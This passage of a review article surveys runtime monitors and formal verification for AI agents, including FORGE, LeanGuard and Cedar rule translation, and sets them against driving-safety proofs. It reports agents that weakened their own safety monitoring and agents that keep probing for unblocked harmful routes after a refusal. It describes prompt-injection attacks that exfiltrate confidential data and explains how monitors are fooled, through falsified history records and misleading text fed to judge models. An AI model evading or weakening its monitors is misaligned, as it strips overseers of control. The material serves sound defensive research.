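The same condition determines when the jobs must stop. Four jobs cost 160 dollars an hour, so the total climbs from 980 to 1,000 in seven and a half minutes, and the monitor must order all four to stop. From that moment, each job costs no more than the 120 dollars set aside for it, so spending ends at 1,000 or below. With only three jobs, the order would have come after 70 minutes. The fourth job was therefore safe to start but probably a bad idea, and an agent that took the monitor into account when planning would not have started it.

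These figures assume that the monitor acts immediately. If it checks only every 15 minutes, a job can run for 3.25 hours after the last check, and a fourth job would bring the total to 1,020, so the monitor would have to refuse it. The 15-minute delay matters for the same reason as the response time in RSS.

Approved calls whose jobs haven't started yet can cause a similar error. If three jobs are running under a limit of four and the agent sends two requests at once, a monitor that counts only running jobs will approve both, and five jobs will run. The monitor has to count each job from the moment it approves the call.

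The guarantee also holds only if the assumed worst case is reasonable. If the provider raises its price to 50 dollars an hour per job, four jobs can cost 600 dollars while they stop, and the agent can spend 1,100 dollars without breaking a rule. A designer could look up the price in a contract, but the 3-hour stopping time would probably come from experience, just as engineers take a braking limit from recorded traffic.

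### Rules about a single call

Simple rules look at one proposed call and a few facts about it. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, provide a small language for writing them, and their main example is a request to send 100 dollars to Bob. Bob is the user's son, but a new employee could have the same name. The rule has three parts:

1. The trigger is a proposed transfer.
2. The check is whether the recipient is someone other than a verified family member.
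3. If so, the host program pauses and asks the user to confirm.

A rule can also stop the agent, run a fixed action, or make the language model re-examine its plan. The last option returns the decision to the component that the monitor was meant to check. Otherwise, ordinary code evaluates the conditions, so the same call in the same state gets the same answer. The rule language is exactly defined, but that does not prove that any particular set of rules prevents harm.

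Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on RedCode-Exec, a benchmark with 25 kinds of risky programming request and 30 examples of each. The rules flagged 333 of the agent's 422 attempts to run a program. Outside two categories in which the programs didn't contain the requested flaw, the rules caught 91%. Wang and colleagues then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 of them, about one in six, run as harmless. In live use, each of these false alarms would have interrupted a user.

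In tests on household robot tasks, the rules stopped every hazardous action in ten categories, such as pouring water onto a laptop. The robot's success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%, a loss of about one in 13 of the safe tasks it could otherwise complete. That is a small loss, but the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks that the benchmark tests.

They also enforced traffic rules in Apollo, an open driving system, and every run in the test scenarios complied with the law. One of their example rules triggers when the vehicle ahead is closer than 10 metres and sets a following distance of 10 metres, whatever the speed. Under RSS, with the values in Intel's library, that distance is long enough only up to about 12 km/h. A rule can therefore pass every test without being based on a calculation of stopping distance.

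The results were worse when OpenAI's o1, a language model, wrote the rules from examples. Those rules caught 87% of the risky programs and 71% of the household hazards, and they prevented lawbreaking in five of eight driving scenarios. Once written, such rules run as predictably as any others, even if they are wrong.

### Rules that follow the data

An email to an outside address may be fine if its content comes from a public document and disastrous if it comes from a confidential file. The call can look the same either way, so the monitor needs a history. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a monitor called FORGE that records where information came from. With the supplier's document that contains a hidden instruction, it works like this:

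1. The agent reads the document, and FORGE labels the result as untrusted.
2. The agent reads a confidential file, and FORGE labels that result as sensitive.
3. Anything the agent produces afterwards inherits both labels, because either text may have influenced it.
4. The agent proposes an email to an outside address. The proposed email carries both labels, so FORGE blocks it.

The rule applies regardless of why the model proposed the email. Palumbo and colleagues write their rules in Datalog, a logic-based language for querying databases. It suits rules about labels that pass from one event to the next, and evaluating a rule always ends with a definite answer.

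Palumbo and colleagues built their system to guarantee that a call the rules deny will never run, as long as every relevant action passes through the monitor before it takes effect and the recorded facts are accurate. The guarantee doesn't cover the content of the rules. Users can have a language model translate written instructions into Datalog, but Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that the model may drop or misstate a condition. A rule can also call a classifier for a fact, which puts a learned judgement inside the monitor.

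In a small trial, an agent's instructions warned it against leaking data, but a hidden message still got it to send top-secret plans to the attacker in all five attempts. With FORGE, it never sent them, and it completed the legitimate email task every time. AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel and office work that plants attacks in the results tools return, gives a better idea of how much the defence interferes with legitimate tasks. In every row below, the host program also repeated the user's request after each batch of results, itself a simple defence.

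| Added defence | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| A language model picks the allowed tools | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, checking each call's arguments | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| FORGE, strict control of information flow | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |

The strict rules forbid any consequential call once untrusted material is in the agent's context. The agent lost more than half of its ordinary tasks under these rules because most office work involves reading something a stranger wrote. The rules in the third row check whether the user asked for the effect and whether the destination comes from an acceptable source. They recover many of those tasks, but the agent still completes a quarter fewer than with no added defence. Compared with the tool filter, FORGE lowers ordinary task completion by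 11 percentage points and reduces successful attacks from 3.1% to 0.9%. That trade is worthwhile for an agent that can empty a bank account, but probably not for one that books meeting rooms.

Enforcement can also help an agent do its job. In τ²-bench, a language model plays a customer and the agent must follow a company's written rules. FORGE raised the average success rate from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. When FORGE blocks a call, it returns an explanation the agent can use to try again. Success on this benchmark depends partly on obeying the company's rules, so a monitor that enforces them has an advantage it lacks in AgentDojo.

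Some of the airline rules depend on the customer's reason for cancelling, which FORGE takes from the conversation. That reason is much harder to guarantee as accurate than an account balance is. The customer may also be lying, though a human clerk would have the same problem.

### Translating written instructions

Companies usually have their rules in prose, and converting hundreds of them by hand is slow. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, automate the conversion into Cedar, an authorisation language from Amazon. Their method has four steps:

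1. A program reads the tool definitions and lists the actions and data that a rule may mention.
2. A language model turns the written instructions into Cedar rules.
3. A deterministic checker looks for syntax errors, data that doesn't exist, rules with no effect, and rules that contradict each other.
4. A second language model judges whether the rules match the meaning of the text. The first model revises them in response to both sets of comments.

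While the agent works, a separate program evaluates the finished rules, and the host blocks the tool call if that program fails. Prompts cannot override a refusal. Mondl and colleagues call the result formally verified. That is true of the Cedar language and the properties in step 3, but only a language model judges whether the rules match the original text.

That step could go wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Cedar is a different language and the method above includes repeated checks, so its error rate may be much lower. But a translation can be valid Cedar and free of contradictions and still not mean what the original rule meant.

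Mondl and colleagues tested their rules on recorded runs of agents that handle medical records. An earlier team had drafted 88 safety rules for this benchmark and hand-coded 23 of them. Mondl and colleagues translated the full set automatically and added constraints from the earlier team's software. On ordinary tasks, the agent tried to write to a record in 259 runs, and the Cedar rules blocked 253 of those runs. On tasks designed to provoke violations, the rules blocked all 99 runs in which the agent tried to write to a record.

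Mondl and colleagues present the high block rate as evidence that their rules cover more of the written text. It could equally be evidence of overcaution, since a monitor that refused every attempt to write would have scored slightly higher. Two of the rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before writing. A live agent might have met both requirements after a refusal and finished the task. Replaying old recordings cannot show whether it would, and Mondl and colleagues did not measure how many tasks agents could still complete.

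Cedar also keeps no record of earlier requests, so a rule such as "check for allergies before prescribing" works only if the surrounding software records the earlier steps and passes them to Cedar along with the request. Mondl and colleagues leave rules about the order of actions to future work.

### Proving that the monitor applies its rules correctly

A well-written rule can still fail if the program that evaluates it has a bug. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) rule this out in *LeanGuard* using Lean, a proof assistant like Isabelle. They wrote the monitor's decision procedure in Lean and gave the rule language a separate mathematical definition. They then proved that, for every possible history, the procedure allows a call exactly when the definition does. Lean checks the proof once, when the developers build the monitor, so the check adds no delay to individual calls.

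LEANGUARD allows a call only if all of these conditions hold:

- At least one rule permits calls of this kind.
- Every requirement that applies is met, for example that the agent has already looked up this reservation.
- No prohibition applies.
- None of the rules ran into missing or malformed data.

The last condition prevents errors caused by missing data. Suppose a rule allows a refund if the order has not already had one. If the refund record is missing, a poorly written program could assume that no refund was made and issue a second one. LEANGUARD treats the missing record as an error and blocks the refund.

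Only trusted records count as evidence, so a note in a tool's output that the customer has agreed has no effect. A real confirmation covers one exact call and can be used only once. LEANGUARD also records a call as sent before the tool runs, which would solve the problem of the two job requests in the budget example.

The proof does not cover how the rules were written. For τ²-bench, a language model helped draft the 45 rules and people corrected them. The proof also assumes that the software supplying the facts is accurate. In the tests, another language model read the conversation to decide whether the customer had confirmed, and it was sometimes wrong.

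Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models of different sizes. Without a monitor, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the company's records. With LEANGUARD, they made none. Given the proof, this result mainly shows that the surrounding software worked. The effect on legitimate work is more informative. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the monitor only refused calls, and to 70.9% when it also explained which rule the call had broken. The drop to 70.9% is small enough to be due to chance.

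LEANGUARD had a much larger effect on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. Direct attacks, in which the person giving the instructions is the attacker, succeeded 57.9% of the time without the monitor and 5.9% with it. But success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The researchers had allowed the agents to read records but not change them, so the monitor refused nearly every useful change along with the harmful ones.

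Telecom tasks rarely involve changing anything, and the agents' ordinary success on them stayed at about 75% while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. Together, the two results show that the permissions, not the proof, reduced ordinary success. They don't show how well LEANGUARD would protect an agent that had the permissions it needed for its work.

Some attacks cause harm through the agent's reply, such as bad advice to a customer, rather than through a tool. Attacks of this kind on customer-service and travel agents succeeded 30.2% of the time with the monitor and 41.0% without it. A general command line, by contrast, is a tool that can do almost anything. LEANGUARD cannot determine the effects of commands run there, so it blocks them.

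### After a refusal

Blocking a harmful call doesn't make the agent do the right thing, which is one of the theoretical limits of enforcement. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service agents in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The survey calls this the "verifier tax". The evidence for it comes mainly from one study, and FORGE's results on the airline tasks suggest the opposite, so the effect probably depends heavily on the agent and on the feedback it gets from the monitor.

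Explaining refusals helps somewhat. When LEANGUARD's refusals included explanations, agents later met the missing requirement and completed 9.1% of the denied actions, compared with 5.5% without them. Agents should not have attempted many of the remaining actions at all, so a high completion rate isn't the goal.

Lean can also search for a corrected call automatically. Suppose an account has spent 60 of a budget of 100 and the agent proposes to spend another 70. The search can suggest 40 and prove that the rules allow it. This resembles a shield that replaces an unsafe steering command with a safe one. Among recorded refusals, 252 calls failed because of their arguments. The search found an allowed correction for 88 of them, typically in 2 milliseconds. Most of these corrections sent a refund to the customer's original payment method.

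Proving that the rules allow the new call doesn't show that the user wants it. Someone has to specify in advance which changes preserve the user's intention, because spending 40 instead of 70 may buy nothing useful. Sankar and colleagues have not yet given these corrections to working agents, but in 22 of the 88 cases the agent later made the same correction by itself, and 16 of those tasks succeeded. This is encouraging, but it shows only that some of the corrections were sensible.

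### Revising the rules after failures

Even with perfect enforcement, agents will meet risks that nobody wrote a rule for. Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *VEPA*, let the rules change in response to mistakes:

1. A language model converts each action into a record with fixed fields, such as the recipient, the sensitivity of the data and whether anyone authorised it.
2. Ordinary code applies the rules to the record. They allow the action, refuse it, or do not cover it.
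3. Feedback identifies wrong decisions, and a language model proposes changes to the rules.
4. A deterministic checker rejects invalid rules and any pair that would give opposite answers for the same record. It also counts how many earlier correct decisions a change would overturn.
5. A new rule takes effect only when enough evidence supports it, and it can lose its force if later feedback contradicts it.

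For example, one rule might block sending confidential data outside the company, and a proposed rule might allow all messages to the auditors. If the auditors are an outside firm, both rules apply to a confidential report addressed to them. The checker finds this overlap before the new rule takes effect, and the language model has to narrow one of the rules.

The checker proves that the rules are consistent, but consistent rules can still be wrong. The checker also depends on the record from the first step. If the language model records an outside firm as part of the company, the rule against sending confidential data outside the company won't apply to data sent to that firm. Even a perfect set of rules would not help here, just as it would not help a driving system whose list of detected objects is missing a pedestrian.

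Nguyen and colleagues compared their method, VEPA, with guardrails that rely on a language model's judgement, using three benchmarks of agent safety and security. VEPA had the best F1 score, which combines missed dangers and false alarms, on the actions that its active rules covered. It kept its lead when some of the feedback was wrong. But a combined score doesn't show how much legitimate work the rules block. The comparison also leaves out actions that no active rule covers, which is where new risks will first appear.

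Waiting for evidence before adopting a rule is reasonable when people can undo the mistakes made in the meantime. But if an agent makes payments that nobody can reverse, it could send several more by mistake before a new refusal rule takes effect. It would be safer to apply a proposed refusal rule immediately, by asking a person to confirm any call the rule would block, and to keep the waiting period for rules that grant permission.

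## Judging how far a guarantee for AI agents reaches

A monitor that watches a program and stops it before a forbidden step cannot enforce every rule, however well the rule is written. In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violations each happen at a definite moment. "Never pay one person more than 500 dollars a day" is a safety property because one particular payment breaks it. The monitor cannot enforce "Every payment eventually gets a confirmation" because a missing confirmation could always arrive later, so there is never a moment when the rule has definitely been broken.

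Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out how much of this theory survives when the program is an agent that uses tools. Ray's example is an assistant that sends emails and makes payments under three rules:

1. Never email personal information to anyone outside an approved list.
2. Never transfer more than a fixed amount to one recipient in a day.
3. Send nothing more after the user withdraws permission.

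The assistant strains four assumptions behind the classical result:

- **Reliable judgement.** A program can check the second and third rules against records. The first needs a judge, usually a language model, to decide whether an email contains personal information, and the judge can be wrong.
- **Reversible effects.** Nobody can recall an email or a payment once it has gone, so the monitor has to decide beforehand.
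- **Limited data.** The second rule needs a separate total for each recipient, and there is no fixed limit on how many recipients there will be.
- **Independent proposals.** Prompt injection can steer what the assistant tries to do next.

Ray has no single theorem that deals with all four, and instead proves separate results under different assumptions.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

The first result covers rules that depend only on facts the monitor can check exactly. A monitor can enforce such a rule perfectly if the rule is a safety property and the monitor has enough memory to track the history the rule depends on. Perfect enforcement blocks every violation and never interferes with a sequence of actions that obeys the rule. The limits on payments and on sending after permission ends both meet these conditions. Like the RSS proof, this result holds whatever the learned policy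 proposes.

The rule about confirmations fails the test. Some monitors for ordinary programs can delay an action, but delaying a payment doesn't help if the supplier confirms only after receiving the money. A designer can replace the rule with a stricter, enforceable one, such as allowing no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed.

A good reason to keep rule languages simple is that the rules are then easier to check before anyone uses them. A designer would like to know whether a rule can ever take effect, since one that never does is probably a mistake. If the language allows two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero, no program can answer this question for every set of rules. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program, so the question is as hard as predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Ray proves that a program can answer the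 designer's question for a more limited language in which counters only go up, which is enough for spending caps and withdrawn permissions.

### The price of a fallible judge

The rule about personal information needs a judge, so its monitor will miss some violations and block some harmless emails. The information available to the monitor sets a lowest possible rate of false alarms for each rate of missed violations, and combining judges that use the same information can't lower it. Getting below that limit requires more information, such as where a recipient's address came from.

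Small error rates also add up. If a judge misses 1% of violations and an attacker gets 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or almost 40%.

Ray tested 23 judges on 132 instructions, 35 of them attacks, from AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted attacks. A statistical method used labelled examples to set each judge's threshold for blocking. With a target of missing at most 5% of attacks, the method could certify only a threshold that blocked everything, for all 23 judges. The sample was too small, because Ray used half the attacks to set each threshold and the standard formula needs at least 19 attacks to certify 5%, even for a judge that catches every one. With a target of 10%, the model Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions.

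These guarantees also assume that future violations will resemble the examples. When Ray added a short misleading text to what the 11 judges read, the share of attacks missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of them.

Recordings of an unmonitored agent cannot show how well a monitor will work. Ray describes two agents that behave identically until a monitor refuses an action, after which one stops and the other proposes a new violation. To see such effects, Ray ran a real agent 949 times under each of three conditions.

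| Monitor | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | – | 25.4% |
| Lenient | 3.2% | 12% | 24.3% |
| Strict | 0.4% | 78% | 18.0% |

The lenient monitor's effect on attacks could be due to chance. In a separate comparison of 389 matched runs, 29 attacks succeeded only without it and 22 succeeded only with it. For the strict monitor, the figures were 34 and 5. Ray attributes the attacks that succeeded only with monitoring to changes in the agent's behaviour after a refusal. The strict monitor clearly made the agent safer, but it blocked nearly four in five calls, and few people would want an assistant that restricted.

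### What formal monitoring catches in recorded attacks

Better rules might partly avoid this drawback. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested rules written in a logic that can refer to earlier events, their data and the time between them. They replayed existing recordings rather than running agents. Five general rules each required approval before one kind of risky action: destroying something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out or operating a device.

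The rules flagged 70.1% of successful AgentDojo attacks and 71.8% of the attacks in STAC, a benchmark in which a series of harmless-looking calls adds up to a harmful result. They also flagged 29.3% of harmless AgentDojo runs. At these rates, if one run in 100 contained a successful attack, only about one alarm in 42 would be genuine. Kekatos and colleagues accept that the general rules are suitable for choosing runs for a person to review, not for blocking calls automatically.

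Four monitoring programs, one of them with a machine-checked algorithm, flagged exactly the same number of STAC attacks, so the logic was not at fault. The problem came from the recordings, which contained almost no approvals and so reduced each rule to a list of risky actions. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and can't approve anything later. In τ-bench, where the user takes part throughout, 52.5% of recordings included explicit permission before the agent changed anything. The false alarm rate might therefore be much lower for an agent that asks first, but τ-bench contains no attacks, so it can't be used to measure how many the rules would catch.

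For banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues did better with a more specific rule, which flagged a transfer only if the recipient had not appeared earlier in the account's records. Compared with flagging every transfer, this rule cut false alarms from 44% to 24%, though it also lowered detection from 79.2% to 70.0%. The false-alarm rates come from only 25 harmless banking runs with the main model, but the improvement also appeared across 700 runs with many models.

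This rule depends on a history that attackers can try to falsify. In a test of that weakness, the rule missed most of the suspicious transfers. A stricter check on where each record came from stopped all the evasions tested without affecting the other results. The two versions of the rule performed identically on ordinary recordings, so a test without an attacker would not have revealed the weakness in the first.

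On AgentDojo, the alarm came before the final harmful call in 52.4% of successful attacks and at that call in another 17.7%. A live monitor could have blocked the call in either case. The rules did worst on R-Judge, a benchmark where much of the harm is in what the agent writes, such as bad advice. They flagged 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones.

### Safe actions and safely completed tasks

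*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports that up to 94% of unsafe actions were blocked, but agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely in most settings. Dantas and colleagues attribute this "verifier tax" to agents that look for other unsafe routes after a refusal, but the study supports a different explanation. The table gives the share of tasks completed, with the share completed without breaking a rule in brackets.

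| Model and task | No monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% (0.0%) | 23.3% (0.0%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% (0.0%) | 21.5% (0.6%) |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% (0.7%) | 25.3% (4.7%) |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% (2.6%) | 5.5% (2.9%) |

The monitor's refusals did not cause the low rate of safe completion, since the rate was the same or slightly lower without the monitor. These two small models rarely finished the tasks safely under any conditions. Their most common violation was making up a customer's details instead of asking for them, and the test software sometimes accepted the made-up details.

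The 94% figure is also misleading. It comes from the retail tasks with GPT-OSS-20B, where the monitor let through a violation and the agent went on to succeed in 20.9% of tasks. The monitor was the same language model as the agent, with the rules added to its instructions. After three refusals in a row, the system ran the agent's last proposal anyway. This happened in only 28 episodes, but it means the monitor was not a safety envelope, because the system could override it. Adding the monitor also made the models process 2 to 2.8 times as much text.

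Sah and colleagues propose having ordinary code check that every identifier came from an earlier tool result, much like the rule about known payees. This should prevent most of the invented details, though they have not tested it. It could not make an agent finish its work, because no monitor can enforce a rule that the task eventually gets done, just as RSS cannot make a stationary car start moving.

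### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

The most ambitious plan for extending such guarantees predates these experiments. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in powerful AI systems, because testers may miss failures that an adversary later finds. They propose three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
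- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

RSS has the same three parts. Its assumptions about braking and response times are a world model, its definition of a blameworthy collision is a specification, and its proof by induction serves as the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues give driving as one of their examples. Monitors check during the journey whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and if they don't, a backup system with fewer rules and weaker assumptions takes over.

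They also treat human behaviour much as RSS does with its reasonable worst case. An accurate model of a person would be extraordinarily complicated, so the world model can instead allow a set of behaviours, and the proof must hold for every one of them.

The world model is much harder to write for an AI agent than for a car, because designers have no equivalent of Newtonian mechanics to start from. They have to decide which quantities to include and how they relate, as well as choose the values. A mistake in that structure is harder to find than a wrong value, because measuring the existing quantities more accurately won't reveal that one is missing.

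Dalrymple and colleagues include the model's uncertainty in the guarantee to answer the objection that the world is too complicated. If the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a plan proved safe for *n* steps has a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ of being safe in reality. If ε is one in 1,000, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. The calculation is sound, but someone has to justify ε, and a model is most likely to be wrong in situations that nobody has measured.

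"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks each component of a guarantee on a scale. The verifier scale runs from 0, for no quantitative guarantee, to 10, for a proof short enough for people to read. The specification scale runs from 0 to 7, for a specification that captures everything people might want in every context. LEANGUARD, the agent monitor with a machine-checked decision procedure, would score at least 9 for its verifier but only about 3 for its specification, the level for hand-written rules about limited properties.

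*Containment Verification* (2026) takes a similar approach to the software around an AI system. Its proof treats the AI's output as unknown, so it covers every action the AI could propose. The guarantee depends on an explicit assumption that events in the proof's model match what happens outside it. If that model represents a tool call as "read file" but the real tool also sends a copy of the file elsewhere, the data leaks even though the proof is valid.

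### Critics and replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers formally checked software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, but this showed only that the program was free of certain internal faults. One analysis Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, and the check did not address the rest. Dickson also points out that self-driving cars use formal methods but still have no guarantee against crashing.

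Hatfield-Dodds argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model has "just moved [the problem] around a bit", because someone must still show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort studying the threats directly.

As with micro-ODDs for driving, moving the uncertainty helps if it becomes easier to test. It does for some agent tasks. For example, a company can compare the shutdown time it assumes for rented computers with records of actual shutdowns. Testing is much harder for an agent that tries to persuade people, because nobody knows which measurements would show that a model of persuasion was adequate.

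The dispute is partly about how much the proposal promises. Martinez Suñe replied to Dickson that the approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero, because the specification can itself set an acceptable probability of harm. In the case of DNA synthesis machines, Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both argue that no one can prove a DNA sequence harmless to humans. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, answers that it never aimed to prove this. A board of experts would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else. This goal is more realistic, but the safety of the list would depend on the experts rather than the proof.

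*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) argues that a world model can be true without being exact. A model that only sets an upper bound of 50 degrees on a temperature does not predict the actual temperature, but it can still support a proof. RSS likewise assumes a limit on the front car's braking without predicting when the driver will brake.

In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that such models could be both true and useful for these systems. Another commenter asked what such a model of human psychology would look like. This is the strongest objection to applying the proposal broadly. A car's braking has a physical limit, but there may be no useful limit on how someone will react to a message. If the model must allow for any reaction, the monitor will have to block every message.

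Driving suggests that monitoring for surprises is useful even when the guarantee is real, although Hatfield-Dodds also argued that it would then be pointless. The guarantee holds only under its assumptions, so a car needs to notice when one of them fails, such as when the road has iced over.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that existing methods cannot give strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems behave, but that continued work may produce practical methods that can. It includes containment measures and the software around a model among the things engineers might verify. Better automated provers will make verification easier, but they can't establish whether the world model is accurate.

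### No common measure of distance to harm

A car's safety monitor measures the distance to other vehicles. This distance shrinks gradually, so the monitor can step in while braking still helps. A spending limit works the same way because money can also be measured. Most harm an agent can do has no such measure. For example, a confidential file attached to a draft email does no harm until the agent sends the email, which leaks the whole file at once.

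Designers therefore have to write separate conditions for each kind of harm. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models that advise the operators of industrial plants. Each proposed action must pass checks on its evidence, the hazard, the adviser's authority, the plant's procedures and the predicted physical consequences. Failing any one check disqualifies the action, however well it does on the others. Engineers must also write a new profile for each plant, whereas RSS can use one following-distance formula for every car. The first release has only two profiles, for a chemical reactor and a distillation column.

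The lack of a common measure also makes it hard to compare how cautious two agent monitors are. For cars, anyone can calculate the distance that each set of values requires at 130 km/h. For agents, a designer can sometimes create a substitute, such as a limit on how many customer records an agent may export before a person must approve more. A leak can then be measured by the number of records, although one record may be far more sensitive than another.

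Agents differ from driving only in degree here. RSS also has no safe distance for flood water or a stopped school bus until someone adds a rule, but it is mainly meant to prevent collisions, and the same distance measure applies to all of them.

### No universal safe stop

Ray's theorem about enforceable rules assumes that a blocked action has no effect on the outside world. This makes refusal safe by definition, and Ray notes that the assumption ignores delays and retries. It fails when a process is already under way.

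If a heat-producing reactor loses its cooling and the monitor refuses every proposed adjustment, the temperature keeps rising. Misra and colleagues therefore treat "hold", "verify" and "escalate" as actions to evaluate like any others, and a plant's profile can include the conditions under which delay becomes unsafe.

RSS bases its proof on braking, which works often enough for that purpose but is not always safe. Zoox cars, for example, stopped in front of oncoming traffic. Stopping is less dependable for an agent, which is more like the Boeing 777, a plane that needs a second controller because it cannot stop in mid-air. The monitor should therefore let an agent start a task only if someone has already prepared a fallback, such as cancelling a booking or restoring a backup. If the fallback is to ask a person, the monitor must also allow for the time that person takes to answer, as RSS does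 for a driver's response time.

### When the agent looks for gaps in the rules

A car's learned policy may drive badly, but it does not plan ways around its monitor. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had disclosed that some of its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring.

A proof that covers every possible proposal holds even if the agent is trying to get round it, because the proof applies to a forbidden call whether it comes from a mistake or a plan. The agent can still cause harm through what the proof leaves out, such as a missing rule, a false record or a fault in the monitor's software. Suppose one in 1,000 ways of doing a task breaks no rule but causes harm. An agent that chose at random would cause harm about once in 1,000 tasks, but one that kept trying new ways after each refusal might find a harmful one during a single long task.

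Dalrymple and colleagues warn of a similar problem with specifications. A measurable proxy for harm may match people's judgement in ordinary use but diverge from it once a capable system optimises against the proxy. A rule can therefore look complete in tests with one agent but have obvious gaps when a better planner replaces that agent.

A good safety record is less informative for an AI agent than for a self-driving car. Waymo's past mileage is useful evidence about next month's safety because pedestrians don't study its cars for weaknesses. An agent's record covers only the gaps in the monitor and its rules that the agent has found so far, and a more capable version may find others. Developers should therefore repeat their tests whenever they replace the model, even if the monitor and its rules stay the same. They should also deny the agent permission to change the monitor, its rules or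 its records.
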